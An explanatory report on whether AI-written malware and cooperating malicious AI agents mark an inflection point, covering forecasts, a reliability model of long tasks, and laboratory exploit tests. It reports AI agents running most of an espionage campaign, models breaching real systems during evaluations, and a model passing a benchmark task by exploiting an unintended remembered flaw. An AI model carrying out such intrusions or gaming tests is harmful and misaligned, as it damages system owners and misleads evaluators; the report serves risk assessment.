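# Inflection points in AI-generated malware and cooperating malicious AI agents

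## What would count as an inflection point

Malware is software written to harm a computer's owner or users, for example by stealing, encrypting or destroying data. Until recently, people wrote all malware by hand. Language models (AI systems that produce text and code in reply to instructions) can now write programs too, and security researchers have asked for several years whether this will change the threat gradually or sharply. In 2024 the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national body for AI and data science, began to look for "inflection points", developments after which the risk rises much faster than before. That work produced three candidates: AI that writes sophisticated malware by itself, AI systems that cooperate in malicious teams, and AI that uses advanced programming tools.

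### The basic terms

*Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (Mercer and Watson, 2024), a CETaS paper, classifies malware by kind and by function. The kinds include viruses, worms, trojans, spyware and ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment for them. The functions are getting onto a machine, gaining rights the malware should not have, staying hidden, doing damage, keeping in touch with its operator and resisting analysis. A language model has probably seen public examples of code for each function, so it can produce code for each. Mercer and Watson argue that this falls well short of producing malware, because a sophisticated program requires strategic decisions about how to trade off stealth, security and functionality. Models have been able to write malicious code for years, and the harder question is whether that code works on a computer that somebody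 is defending.

Malware often gets into a system through a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets an attacker break its security. Vulnerabilities come from coding mistakes, careless configuration, complexity and tight release schedules. An exploit is code or a procedure that takes advantage of one. *Generative AI in Cyber Security*, an unedited draft by Mercer and Watson (2024), cites prices of up to $7 million for a single exploit. The expensive ones usually target zero-days, which are vulnerabilities that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Mercer and Watson use "zero-day" only for flaws unknown to the maker, and call a flaw "one-day" once it is public but still unpatched. The distinction matters for judging AI because a model can read the description of a public flaw but has no description of an unknown one to work from.

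An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and take many steps towards a goal without being told each one. CFG, a European think tank, describes agents as planning and carrying out tasks through software tools and other models. An agent team is several agents that divide a task and exchange results, normally under one operator. Agents interest attackers because they are autonomous. *Hacking with AI*, a February 2024 report by the Atlantic Council's research lab DFRLab, defined autonomy as stringing actions together without human intervention. It found no evidence of attackers using AI that way, so it is a useful baseline.

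Many attacks involve no malware. Mercer and Watson cite the security company CrowdStrike, which found that 75% of the intrusions it detected in 2023 were malware-free. It was easier for attackers to trick people out of their passwords, or to buy access from someone who already had it, than to get malware past modern antivirus products. So malware could change sharply without a sharp change in computer crime, and vice versa.

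### Where the three candidates come from

In June 2024, Mercer and Watson asked whether generative AI could autonomously create novel malware that exploits previously unknown vulnerabilities and evades state-of-the-art defences. They concluded that the models of the day could not. To do so, a system would have to work without human correction, find a flaw that nobody has published, and produce malware that gets past good security software. A system could meet one of these requirements and fail the others, so an announcement that AI "can now write malware" doesn't establish that it meets all three.

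A second CETaS paper, published a month later, introduced the phrase "inflection points". In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) combined the views of government practitioners with the existing literature to forecast where generative AI could significantly increase risks to society. They covered malicious code, radicalisation and the planning of physical attacks. They also considered how ready malicious actors are to adopt the technology and the wider conditions they work in. On this view, a new capability would not change the risk very much if no criminal group trusted it enough to use it.

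A later article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, summarises the CETaS research and gives the short list of three. CREST introduces the list with "may include", so these are candidates and the list is not exhaustive. In CREST's account, regulatory changes and new applications can also produce inflection points, and the same advance can help defenders as much as attackers.

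The three candidates are not equally good tests. AI that writes sophisticated malware autonomously is a reasonably clear one, once Mercer and Watson's question is used to define "sophisticated". Cooperation in malicious teams is vaguer, because it doesn't specify whether the team has to achieve anything that a single agent could not. The use of advanced programming tools is the weakest. Mercer and Watson were already describing research systems that paired language models with fuzzers, which are programs that feed software random or malformed input to see whether it fails. One of these systems, TitanFuzz, ran 30% more of the code in one machine-learning library and 51% more in another than the best earlier fuzzers. If using such tools were enough, this inflection point would have passed before anyone proposed it.

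The candidates also overlap. An AI system that writes working malware by itself would almost certainly need programming tools to build and test it, and an agent team consists of agents that use tools. Tool use is probably better treated as part of the other two than as a separate inflection point.

### Three meanings of the phrase

Merriam-Webster gives two senses of *inflection point*, a loose one (a turning point) and a mathematical one (a point where a curve changes the direction in which it bends). People who write about AI and security often mean a third thing, the crossing of a threshold. The same data can show an inflection point in one sense but not in another.

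In the mathematical sense, an inflection point is a point where a curve's second derivative changes sign. If R(t) is the level of risk at time t, the first derivative R′ is the speed at which risk is growing, and the second derivative R″ is positive when that speed is rising and negative when it is falling. If risk doubles every year, so that R(t) = R₀ · 2ᵗ, then R″ is always positive and the curve has no inflection point, however high the risk gets. The apparent "knee" in a chart of this curve, where the line starts to rise steeply, moves when the range of the axes changes.

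The S-shaped curve commonly used to describe how a new technology spreads through a population has an inflection point. If risk follows R(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling and k sets the pace, R″ changes from positive to negative at t₀, when risk is at half its ceiling. Growth is fastest at that point and then slows. People who warn of an inflection point in AI malware usually mean nearly the opposite, that growth is about to speed up.

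In the threshold sense, an inflection point is the moment when some quantity passes a level that matters, even if it grows in a straight line. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the phrase this way in November 2025, in a passage that the investment platform OurCrowd reposted. It said models had become "genuinely useful" in cybersecurity, to attackers as well as defenders, and based this partly on evaluations in which cyber capabilities had doubled in six months. If capabilities kept doubling at that rate, the curve would have no inflection point in the mathematical sense, but it could easily have crossed the line between useless and useful.

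A threshold of this kind has to name an actor as well as a task. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* makes the point in its account of dangerous-capability tests, which ask what a model can enable a particular actor to accomplish. Help that transforms the prospects of a beginner may be worth nothing to an intelligence service. (Companies' policies for AI models set thresholds in a stricter way, in advance and with a stated response attached.)

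In ordinary speech, an inflection point is a turning point, and almost anything qualifies. Meisel (2024), writing about foreign policy in *Accelerating change but not necessarily an inflection point*, warns of "inflection-point fatigue", in which officials who hear too often that this time is different stop listening, even when it is. Meisel asks people who use the term to be clear about what does and does not qualify.

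The CETaS researchers and CREST use "inflection point" loosely. CREST describes moments when risk levels "rise non-linearly", but that describes any rise that doesn't follow a straight line, including steady doubling from the outset. Both seem to mean that AI acquires some capability (a threshold) and that risk then climbs much faster than before (a change of slope).

The second part is hard to check. If risk R was already growing exponentially, it will rise faster after any date, so comparing "before" with "after" would make every candidate look like an inflection point. A fair test compares later risk with the earlier trend carried forward. A jump in the proportional growth rate, R′/R, would show a departure from that trend, because the rate stays constant under steady doubling. Detecting a jump requires a consistently measured record of harm that starts well before the development.

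### Four degrees of AI involvement

People use "AI malware" to describe different situations, which causes much of the disagreement about how far it has advanced. It helps to separate these situations by when the language model takes part and who chooses the steps of the attack.

| Degree | When the model takes part | Who chooses the steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI-assisted malware | While a person writes the program | The person |
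| AI-generated malware | Before the attack, writing most or all of the program | The person who orders and uses the program |
| AI-enabled malware | While the malware is running | The program, partly on the basis of the model's replies |
| AI-run operation | Throughout the intrusion | AI agents, for most steps |

Assistance is the oldest and most ordinary case. Mercer and Watson collected reports of hackers who used ChatGPT to "improve" existing information-stealing malware. They say a model can play a "directing" or an "assisting" role, depending on the user's skill and the difficulty of the task. An expert hands over the tedious parts and corrects the model's mistakes, while a beginner follows its directions. The finished program may look the same in both cases, but only the beginner has done something they couldn't do before.

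The usual example of a group using AI-generated malware is FunkSec, a criminal group with apparently limited technical skill that was briefly the world's most prolific ransomware actor in 2024. According to Global Initiative, an organisation that studies organised crime, the security company Check Point found that AI had generated much of the group's code. That may still be less than half, so FunkSec's malware is a borderline case between AI-generated and AI-assisted. The distinction is also hard to draw because nobody outside the group saw how the code was written.

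AI-enabled malware queries a language model while it runs, so some of its instructions need not be written into the program in advance. TechRadar's *Experts tried to get AI to create malicious security threats* describes how researchers at the security company Netskope tested whether models could supply working malicious code to replace prewritten instructions. The older GPT-3.5 produced such code immediately, GPT-5 tended to return harmless alternatives, and the code often failed under realistic conditions. This was a laboratory test, so it illustrates the category but does not measure how common such malware is.

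In an AI-run operation, agents choose and carry out most steps of an intrusion, with or without malware. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, for example, AI carried out most of the work and people stepped in at a few decision points.

Attackers need not move through the table's rows in order. A person can write AI-enabled malware entirely by hand, and an AI-run operation may use only stolen passwords and ordinary administrative software. The rows can also overlap. Mercer and Watson speculated about malware that is itself an autonomous agent and makes its own plans on the victim's network, and such malware would belong to at least two rows. Of the three candidate inflection points, autonomous malware-writing corresponds to the AI-generated row, and malicious teams belong mostly to AI-run operations.

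### Three layers of evaluation

Evidence about inflection points comes from different places, and a framework from Google DeepMind offers a way to sort it. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023) borrows an idea from safety engineering. Engineers once judged a plant safe by checking each component, then learned that accidents in complex systems also come from interactions between sound components and the people who operate them. Whether an AI capability does harm similarly depends on its surroundings, so the paper proposes evaluating at three layers.

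The capability layer covers the AI system and its technical parts in isolation. The human interaction layer covers what happens when people use the system, and the systemic impact layer covers its effects on society, the economy and the natural environment. The worked example is misinformation. One can test how often a model states falsehoods, then whether people who read them believe them, and then whether public trust in shared sources of information declines.

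The same layers apply to malware. A laboratory can test whether a model writes a working exploit. A study with human participants can measure uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than with the other means they have. Researchers can also count intrusions, victims and losses, while accounting for defenders' use of the same technology. Weidinger and colleagues stress that the layers overlap and need not come in sequence. For instance, when a professional tester tries to extract harmful output from a model, the result describes the model, but the effort required also indicates how hard it would be for a malicious user to do the same.

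Most of the work has gone into the capability layer. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the evaluations in the team's survey addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact. CREST swaps the last two figures, but the survey team's own page is the better authority. DeepMind adjusted the chart's colours in November 2023, and a reader of the earlier version could easily have matched the numbers to the wrong bars. In either version, the two outer layers together account for 14.4% of the evaluations.

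The survey covered all social and ethical risks, from stereotyping to environmental damage, and these percentages don't show what share of evaluations dealt with cybersecurity. It included evaluations that its authors and reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, and counted a small set of test questions the same as a long field study. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a more systematic review by much of the same team, found the same imbalance. It covered more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and mid-December 2023, and listed malicious use among the least covered areas. Part of its explanation is that AI developers are used to automated benchmarks and publish the results when they announce a model.

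Both counts are about three years old, though later work suggests the habit persisted. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) describes developers and buyers still relying on static benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) for decisions about real-world use. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) cites reviews finding that most safety evaluations examined single replies to prompts researchers had chosen. In cybersecurity, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* (2025) argues that many papers treat a model's success on a test task as direct evidence of risk, when it offers only limited insight into it.

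This imbalance makes an inflection point hard to identify. All three candidates are capabilities, so laboratory tests can show when they arrive. But a capability is an inflection point only if it raises risk, and that rise would happen among attackers, victims and defenders, where evaluators have looked least. Rauh and colleagues add that without evidence from real settings, it is hard to set well-grounded performance thresholds.

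At the 2026 CETaS showcase, the centre's director, Alexander Babuta, said that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could find previously undiscovered vulnerabilities in real systems and exploit them autonomously, according to Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking*. Two years earlier, Mercer and Watson had treated AI's inability to do this as one of the main obstacles to AI-made malware. Babuta was still optimistic about the outlook, which is consistent with the new capability if defenders find and fix the flaws before attackers use them.

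## Expert forecasts and how they have fared

Governments and researchers have published forecasts about AI and malware since early 2024, some with dates and degrees of confidence. Enough time has passed to check several of them. The forecasters generally underestimated the models' capabilities and were more accurate about what attackers would do with them.

### The June 2024 verdict

In June 2024, Mercer and Watson concluded that AI could not yet create novel and effective malware by itself. Their evidence was that detections of novel malware had not risen noticeably since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. They also argued that two obstacles stood in the way: a model would have to find and exploit vulnerabilities, and it would have to balance stealth, security and function.

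The observation is weaker than it looks because it rests on a CrowdStrike report about 2023, which covers roughly the first nine months after GPT-4's release. The count may have stayed flat because models couldn't write working malware, because attackers hadn't tried very hard to get them to, or because AI-written programs replaced hand-written ones. A count of detections is also most likely to miss malware that evades state-of-the-art defences, which is the kind Mercer and Watson were asking about.

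Mercer and Watson based their argument about vulnerabilities on the limits of training data. Models learn from public code, and the best malicious code isn't public, because exploits are worth too much to publish and only states, platform owners and security vendors have access to the most sophisticated malware. The makers of specialised models such as WormGPT trained them on malicious material, which gave the models more examples to learn from, but still not the best ones. Mercer and Watson also thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, could not fully reason or understand context.

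This obstacle began to weaken within the year. In 2024 Google's Big Sleep project produced what Google called the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory-safety flaw in widely used software. By 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws by itself, and a British official said it had found thousands, some of which human experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades. The Record, which reported the remark, adds that the government's own AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models, gave a more measured assessment. The data argument most likely failed because finding flaws depends more on general skill with code than on having seen secret exploits.

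Progress on the second obstacle is harder to judge because the stealth a program needs depends on who is defending the computer, and Mercer and Watson didn't specify what a successful balance would look like. Finding a flaw gets an attacker in, but it doesn't show that a model can keep a program hidden and working while defenders look for it.

The paper predicted that AI-generated code would have a limited near-term impact and possibly cause profound disruption "over a longer time horizon". It gave no dates or probabilities, so almost any outcome would fit the prediction. It was probably right about mid-2024, but its explanation of why the models fell short has held up poorly.

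### Official forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has been more precise. Its assessments use terms such as "unlikely", "realistic possibility", "highly likely" and "almost certain", each of which stands for a set range of probabilities. They draw on classified intelligence as well as public material, so outsiders can't check all the reasoning. The NCSC's first assessment of AI, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, appeared in January 2024, and its second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, in May 2025.

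| Assessment | Forecast | Stated confidence | Result by December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2024 | AI will raise the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Hard to score |
| January 2024 | Attackers will achieve more advanced uses of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Right, on the public record |
| May 2025 | AI tools will give a wider range of attackers the ability to break into systems | Highly likely | Right |
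| May 2025 | Attackers will develop fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Still open |

The forecast made with the highest confidence is the hardest to score, because the NCSC wrote that increases in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would themselves indicate that attackers had harnessed AI. Any increase would therefore confirm the forecast, whatever caused it. The public signs of an increase also came late. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI would transform attack and defence within months. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that by September software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks.

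On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This doesn't show that the total number of attacks rose, because existing attackers may have switched to AI tools. But the details match the forecast that the tools would spread. In Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the NCSC describes attackers taking agent software meant for authorised security testing and running it on cheap open models or on access from illegal resellers.

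The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new. This matches both assessments, which predicted that the threat would come from improvements to existing techniques. It is probably the agency's best forecast, though the NCSC is evaluating its own work.

The forecast about fully automated attacks was tested within six months, when Anthropic reported the espionage campaign. Strictly speaking, the forecast held, because people still made a few of the decisions. But it is hard to disprove, since only an attack that is fully automated, end-to-end and advanced would count against it, and "to 2027" could mean the start or the end of that year. A defender facing such a campaign might not notice whether people were making any of the decisions.

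In its January 2024 assessment, the NCSC agreed with Mercer and Watson that data was the constraint on AI-generated malware. It judged that AI could generate malware that evaded current security filters, but only if trained on good exploit data, and saw a "realistic possibility" that highly capable states had enough. It expected AI to give organised criminals "minimal uplift" in malware and exploits, and novices "moderate uplift" from a low base. These forecasts assumed no significant breakthrough in AI. In its 2025 assessment, the NCSC dropped that assumption and warned, "Technical surprise is likely". The warning is fair, but it makes the more specific forecasts around it less informative.

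The newest forecasts run to 2028. In November 2026, the NCSC said in its annual review that it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by then, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). This forecast is close to trivial if "AI-powered" covers any ransomware whose author used a coding assistant, but much bolder if it means malware that queries a model while running.

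The review also predicts that attackers will use AI more to scale up existing tactics than to find new vulnerabilities, according to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026). AI models are very good at finding new vulnerabilities, and the same article mentions two critical ones that AI had just helped to find in a programming language behind 70% of websites. But attackers have little reason to use a new flaw against an organisation that hasn't fixed the old ones. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports a similar NCSC judgement that attackers will likely use AI by 2028 to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale.

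The NCSC changed its tone within a month of the review, publishing *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* on 1 December 2026. It did so after two models solved the hardest practice network that AISI had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. In early 2024 the NCSC had described AI's use in attacks as an evolution of risk and not a revolution. The two statements are compatible because the 2026 one is about what models can do and the 2024 one is about what happens to victims, but they show how far capability and harm had diverged.

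The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026), a review of the evidence with contributions from more than 100 experts, was more cautious. It describes three paths for progress to 2030 as plausible in its summary (a slowdown, continuation at the current rate or dramatic acceleration) and gives no probabilities for them there. The report found more evidence than a year earlier of AI being used in real attacks, most of it from AI companies' own analyses. It also found that agents could reliably complete some coding tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes the year before.

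Any outcome would be consistent with a forecast like that, but the early evidence favours the faster paths. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The length would multiply by about 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second. Two later models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI says it is unclear whether they mark a new trend.

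### Can steady progress produce a sudden change?

Even if models improve at a constant pace, their success on long tasks can rise abruptly. If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each one with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. With 20 steps, a model that is 90% reliable at each step finishes about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰), while one that is 99% reliable finishes about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

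Suppose the error rate per step halves at regular intervals, from 20% to 10%, 5%, 2.5% and 1.25%. The chance of finishing then rises from 1% to 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%. The error rate falls by the same proportion each time, but an observer who saw only finished tasks would see almost nothing, then a rapid rise, then a levelling off, which is an S-shaped curve with an inflection point. If ε is the error rate and n is the number of steps, the chance of finishing is roughly e^(−nε). It grows fastest when nε = 1, meaning one expected error per run, and is then about 37%.

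The rush would still take more than a year. In this model, raising per-step reliability from 90% to 99% makes the tasks an AI can finish half the time about ten times longer, which is a little over three doublings. If task length is a fair stand-in for the number of steps, that would take about 27 months at AISI's older rate and 16 months at its newer one. The rush would also come at different times for different tasks. An AI with 90% reliability already finishes a five-step task 59% of the time, and one with 99% finishes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. Total risk combines many tasks of different lengths, so it should rise more smoothly than success on any one of them.

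Retrying failed steps could raise success rates much faster than improving the model. If a model is 90% reliable at each step and gets a second attempt, both attempts fail only 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1). One retry per step therefore raises the chance of finishing a 20-step task from 12% to 82% with the same model. The software around a model could thus produce a jump in capability that tests of the model alone would not have predicted.

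The calculation assumes that every failure is recoverable. If only a fraction q of them are, the reliability of a step becomes p + (1 − p)qp. When q is 1, the chance of finishing is 82%. It falls to 52% when q is three quarters, to 32% when q is a half and to 20% when q is a quarter. So a retry helps a lot only if nearly all failures are recoverable, and there are at least three reasons why they might not be:

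- The model may not notice the failure. Some steps fail visibly, as when a program won't run, but others produce a plausible wrong answer that spoils everything after it. Bengio and colleagues list recovering from basic errors in longer workflows among the things that leading systems struggled with in early 2026.
- The second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. A model that misunderstands a system will probably misunderstand it again, so the two attempts aren't independent.
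- The failure may end the operation. On a defended network a failed attempt can alert somebody, and then there may be no second one.

The steps also differ in reliability. If a task has nineteen steps that each succeed 99% of the time and one that succeeds 10% of the time, the average reliability is about 95%, but the chance of finishing is only 8%. Improving the nineteen easy steps would barely help, whereas getting the hard one to 99% would raise the chance of finishing to 82%. This is the strongest case for a sudden change, and Mercer and Watson's obstacles fit it well, because a single missing ability can hold back everything else.

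Variation between targets, by contrast, raises the success rate on long tasks for the same average reliability. If a model is 100% reliable per step against half of all targets and 80% reliable against the rest, it averages 90% per step but completes a 20-step task about 51% of the time, with nearly all of those successes against the easy half. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is may therefore do well long before the average figures look alarming. Such an attacker also doesn't need an 82% success rate, because 12 successes in 100 cheap attempts may be plenty.

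I think the argument does show that a sudden rise in capability is possible without a sudden advance in research.

### Attackers who need no malware

Better malware may still change little, because most attackers don't need it. CrowdStrike reported that 75% of intrusions in 2023 were malware-free. At that rate, doubling the number of intrusions that use malware would raise the total by only 25%, and doubling the total would require five times as many of them.

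More recent evidence points the same way. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that most successful attacks in the year to August 2026 relied on known flaws in internet-facing systems, stolen credentials, or tricking people. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or exploitation of public-facing applications or remote services. These figures describe how attackers got in, and some attackers will have installed malware afterwards, so the figures don't update the 75%.

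The argument has two weaknesses. It relies on the number of intrusions, but harm depends on what attackers do once inside, and a minority of attacks could easily cause most of the damage. It also depends on the 75% staying the same. If AI made modern antivirus products easy to evade, attackers might return to malware, as Mercer and Watson themselves note.

The argument also covers only malware. It is no reason to worry less about AI-run operations, since an agent can log in with a stolen password as easily as a person can. Martin reports that in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly through basic means such as exposed credentials. If attackers find that agents do well with such methods, AI could sharply increase the number of intrusions while the share involving malware falls.

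### Adoption and impact

Both arguments leave out the attackers' own decisions. In *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda, two researchers at Cisco, start from a standard risk assessment, which identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates its consequences. A test of a model's skill identifies a hazard and provides part of the frequency estimate, but it gives no information about the consequences.

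How often attackers use a capability depends partly on how reliably the model performs. It also depends on whether the capability cuts their costs, lets them attack many more targets at once, requires little expertise and gets past existing defences at least as well as their current methods. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible and whether it lets people attack who couldn't before.

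Phishing is their main example. The FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release, even though language models write fluent emails cheaply and so seem to satisfy all the conditions for adoption. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, a non-profit that counts such attacks, recorded a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away domain names. If that explanation is right, the work of writing emails was probably never what limited phishing.

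Another possible explanation, according to Lukošiūtė and Swanda, is that researchers tested the wrong skill. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers make their emails implausible on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. Those scammers would not need a model that writes more convincing emails. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also say that adoption may be gradual, in which case the increase would come later.

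Lukošiūtė and Swanda then applied the framework to people who use chat assistants for help with attacks. They found that the models complied with most requests and gave moderately accurate answers. They rated the risk as only moderate because the help gave attackers little operational advantage and had limited potential for harm. Their rating applies to assistants answering questions in early 2025, not to agents that carry out the steps themselves.

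Lukošiūtė and Swanda's framework fits the events of late 2026 quite well. The NCSC attributed the growth in AI-assisted attacks largely to the availability of agent software and cheap models, which lower the cost and expertise required. It also said the tools gave attackers no capability they didn't already have access to. In the framework's terms, the conditions for adoption had improved but the attacks had not become more novel, so one would expect more attacks of a familiar kind.

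Using the framework to predict this would have been much harder. Lukošiūtė and Swanda list the factors without saying how to weigh them, or how much cheaper an attack has to become before criminals change their habits. In 2025 a forecaster could have used the list to justify expecting a rise within months or no rise for years.

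## Laboratory tests of single AI systems

*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, April 2024) describes one of the first widely reported tests of an AI agent on real software flaws. The researchers collected 15 publicly known flaws, mostly in open-source software, and rebuilt the flawed systems on isolated machines. They gave an agent running on GPT-4 the public description of each flaw, and it exploited 13 of the 15 (87%). Nine other models and two widely used vulnerability scanners exploited none.

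The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. Single attempts worked 40% of the time, and at that rate at least one of five independent attempts would succeed about 92% of the time, so retrying accounts for most of the difference. When the researchers took the descriptions away, the agent correctly identified five flaws but exploited only one. The descriptions must therefore have been helping with exploitation as well as identification, which doesn't quite fit the researchers' conclusion that GPT-4 was much better at exploiting flaws than at finding them.

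Later that month, Rohlf (2024) questioned the result in *No, LLM Agents can not Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*. Rohlf found public exploits for 11 of the 15 flaws. The agent had a description of each flaw and could search the web, so it may have looked up the exploits. Fang and colleagues had guarded against a different problem, that the flaws might have been in GPT-4's training data. Eleven of the flaws (the same number by coincidence) became public after that data ended, and the agent exploited nine of them. This makes recall from training data an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out a web search. Only records of what the agent did in each run could show whether it used exploits it found online.

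Fang and colleagues estimated a cost of $8.80 per successful exploit, compared with $25 for a human expert, assuming the expert needs half an hour. The test was still somewhat relevant to risk because an attacker can also search the web, but it was weak evidence that a model could devise an exploit by itself. Evaluators have since started to cut off internet access, use newer flaws and check how a model reached its answer.

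### Short tasks and time horizons

Testing usually starts with "capture the flag" puzzles from hacking competitions, in which the competitor breaks into a deliberately flawed program to retrieve a hidden string of characters. These puzzles are quick to run and a computer can check the answers, but they no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Anthropic ran 35 puzzles from a public collection called Cybench on Claude Mythos Preview, which solved each one on a single try, according to *Section 3*, an online summary of the company's evaluation. OpenAI has retired its own puzzle set because recent models score too close to the maximum, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

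AISI grades its tasks by the experience a person would need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes 70 tasks that test specific skills, such as finding flaws in websites or working out what a compiled program does. Of these, 25 suit someone with one to three years in cybersecurity, and only 8 require ten years or more.

To track progress on such tasks over time, AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate. Length is measured by the time a skilled person needs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses a success rate of 80% and estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed that often at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

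A common way to calculate a horizon is to fit a curve to a model's successes and failures. If t is the time a person needs, the chance of success might be

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is then h · 4^(−1/β), which is a quarter of h when β is 1. To locate h, the evaluator needs some tasks that the model fails. If it solves everything, the data contain no falling part of the curve, and h could be almost anything above the length of the longest task.

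AISI has now run into this problem. Its suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI deliberately holds scores down with this limit of 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per task, because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

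So the claim that these two models beat the earlier trend is sound, but nobody can say by how much. The trend itself is also uncertain, because AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. If all the estimates were too long by the same factor, the horizons would be wrong but the doubling time would not change. Errors in only the longest tasks' estimates would change the doubling time as well, and those tasks have the fewest human timings. When AISI left out one model at a time to check whether any single model drove the result, the doubling time ranged from 4.1 to 5.0 months, compared with 4.7 months for the full set.

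### Programming skill

Time horizons for ordinary programming have grown at nearly the same pace. Using data from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, AISI calculates that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. The two organisations use different tasks and a slightly different selection of models, so the agreement is decent evidence that the trend isn't peculiar to AISI's tests.

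Other programming tests show how much the tools have improved since 2024, when Mercer and Watson described language models that supplied inputs to fuzzers. Mythos 5 scored 88% on Terminal-Bench, a coding benchmark, according to LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*. In a test by OpenAI, its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026, fixed 78% of 41 real bugs from the company's own research experiments. Each bug had taken experienced researchers hours to days to fix.

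This skill carries over to attacks because the work is largely the same. A programmer fixing a bug reads unfamiliar code, guesses why it misbehaves, runs it to test the guess and tries again. Someone looking for a vulnerability works the same way, but is trying to make the program misbehave. Both use debuggers, which show what a program is doing as it runs. Attackers often have to work without the source code, and models have improved at that too. Astra solved 99.2% of 262 reverse-engineering problems within four attempts, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 68.7%. The problems were built from privately written programs, so their answers could not have leaked.

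A developer therefore can't easily make a model much better at programming without also making it better at finding flaws. Models have gradually gained this skill as part of a product that millions of people want.

### Known flaws and leaked answers

Tests on known flaws are now much harder than the one in 2024. ExploitBench covers 41 flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. Each model gets five attempts per flaw, with partial credit for progress and full credit for making V8 run code of the attacker's choosing. Mythos 5 scored 78%, according to LeoDex, and Astra scored 100%.

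OpenAI warns that the perfect score may be inflated. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, recalled a different one from its training data, and used that to take control. Rohlf's objection is harder to address in this case, because cutting off the internet doesn't remove answers the model has memorized. Still, Astra did take control of a program by using something it knew, as human experts often do. The score is misleading mainly as a guide to how Astra would handle a flaw unlike anything in its training data.

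OpenAI therefore built a second test set from flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the set has 20 serious flaws in the same browser component, and that Astra far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol on it. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post, gives Astra's score as 39.0%. The drop from 100% probably overstates the effect of leaked answers, because the old benchmark takes the best of five attempts and rewards partial progress, whereas OpenAI describes the new result as a rate of full success. Leaked answers also can't explain how Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

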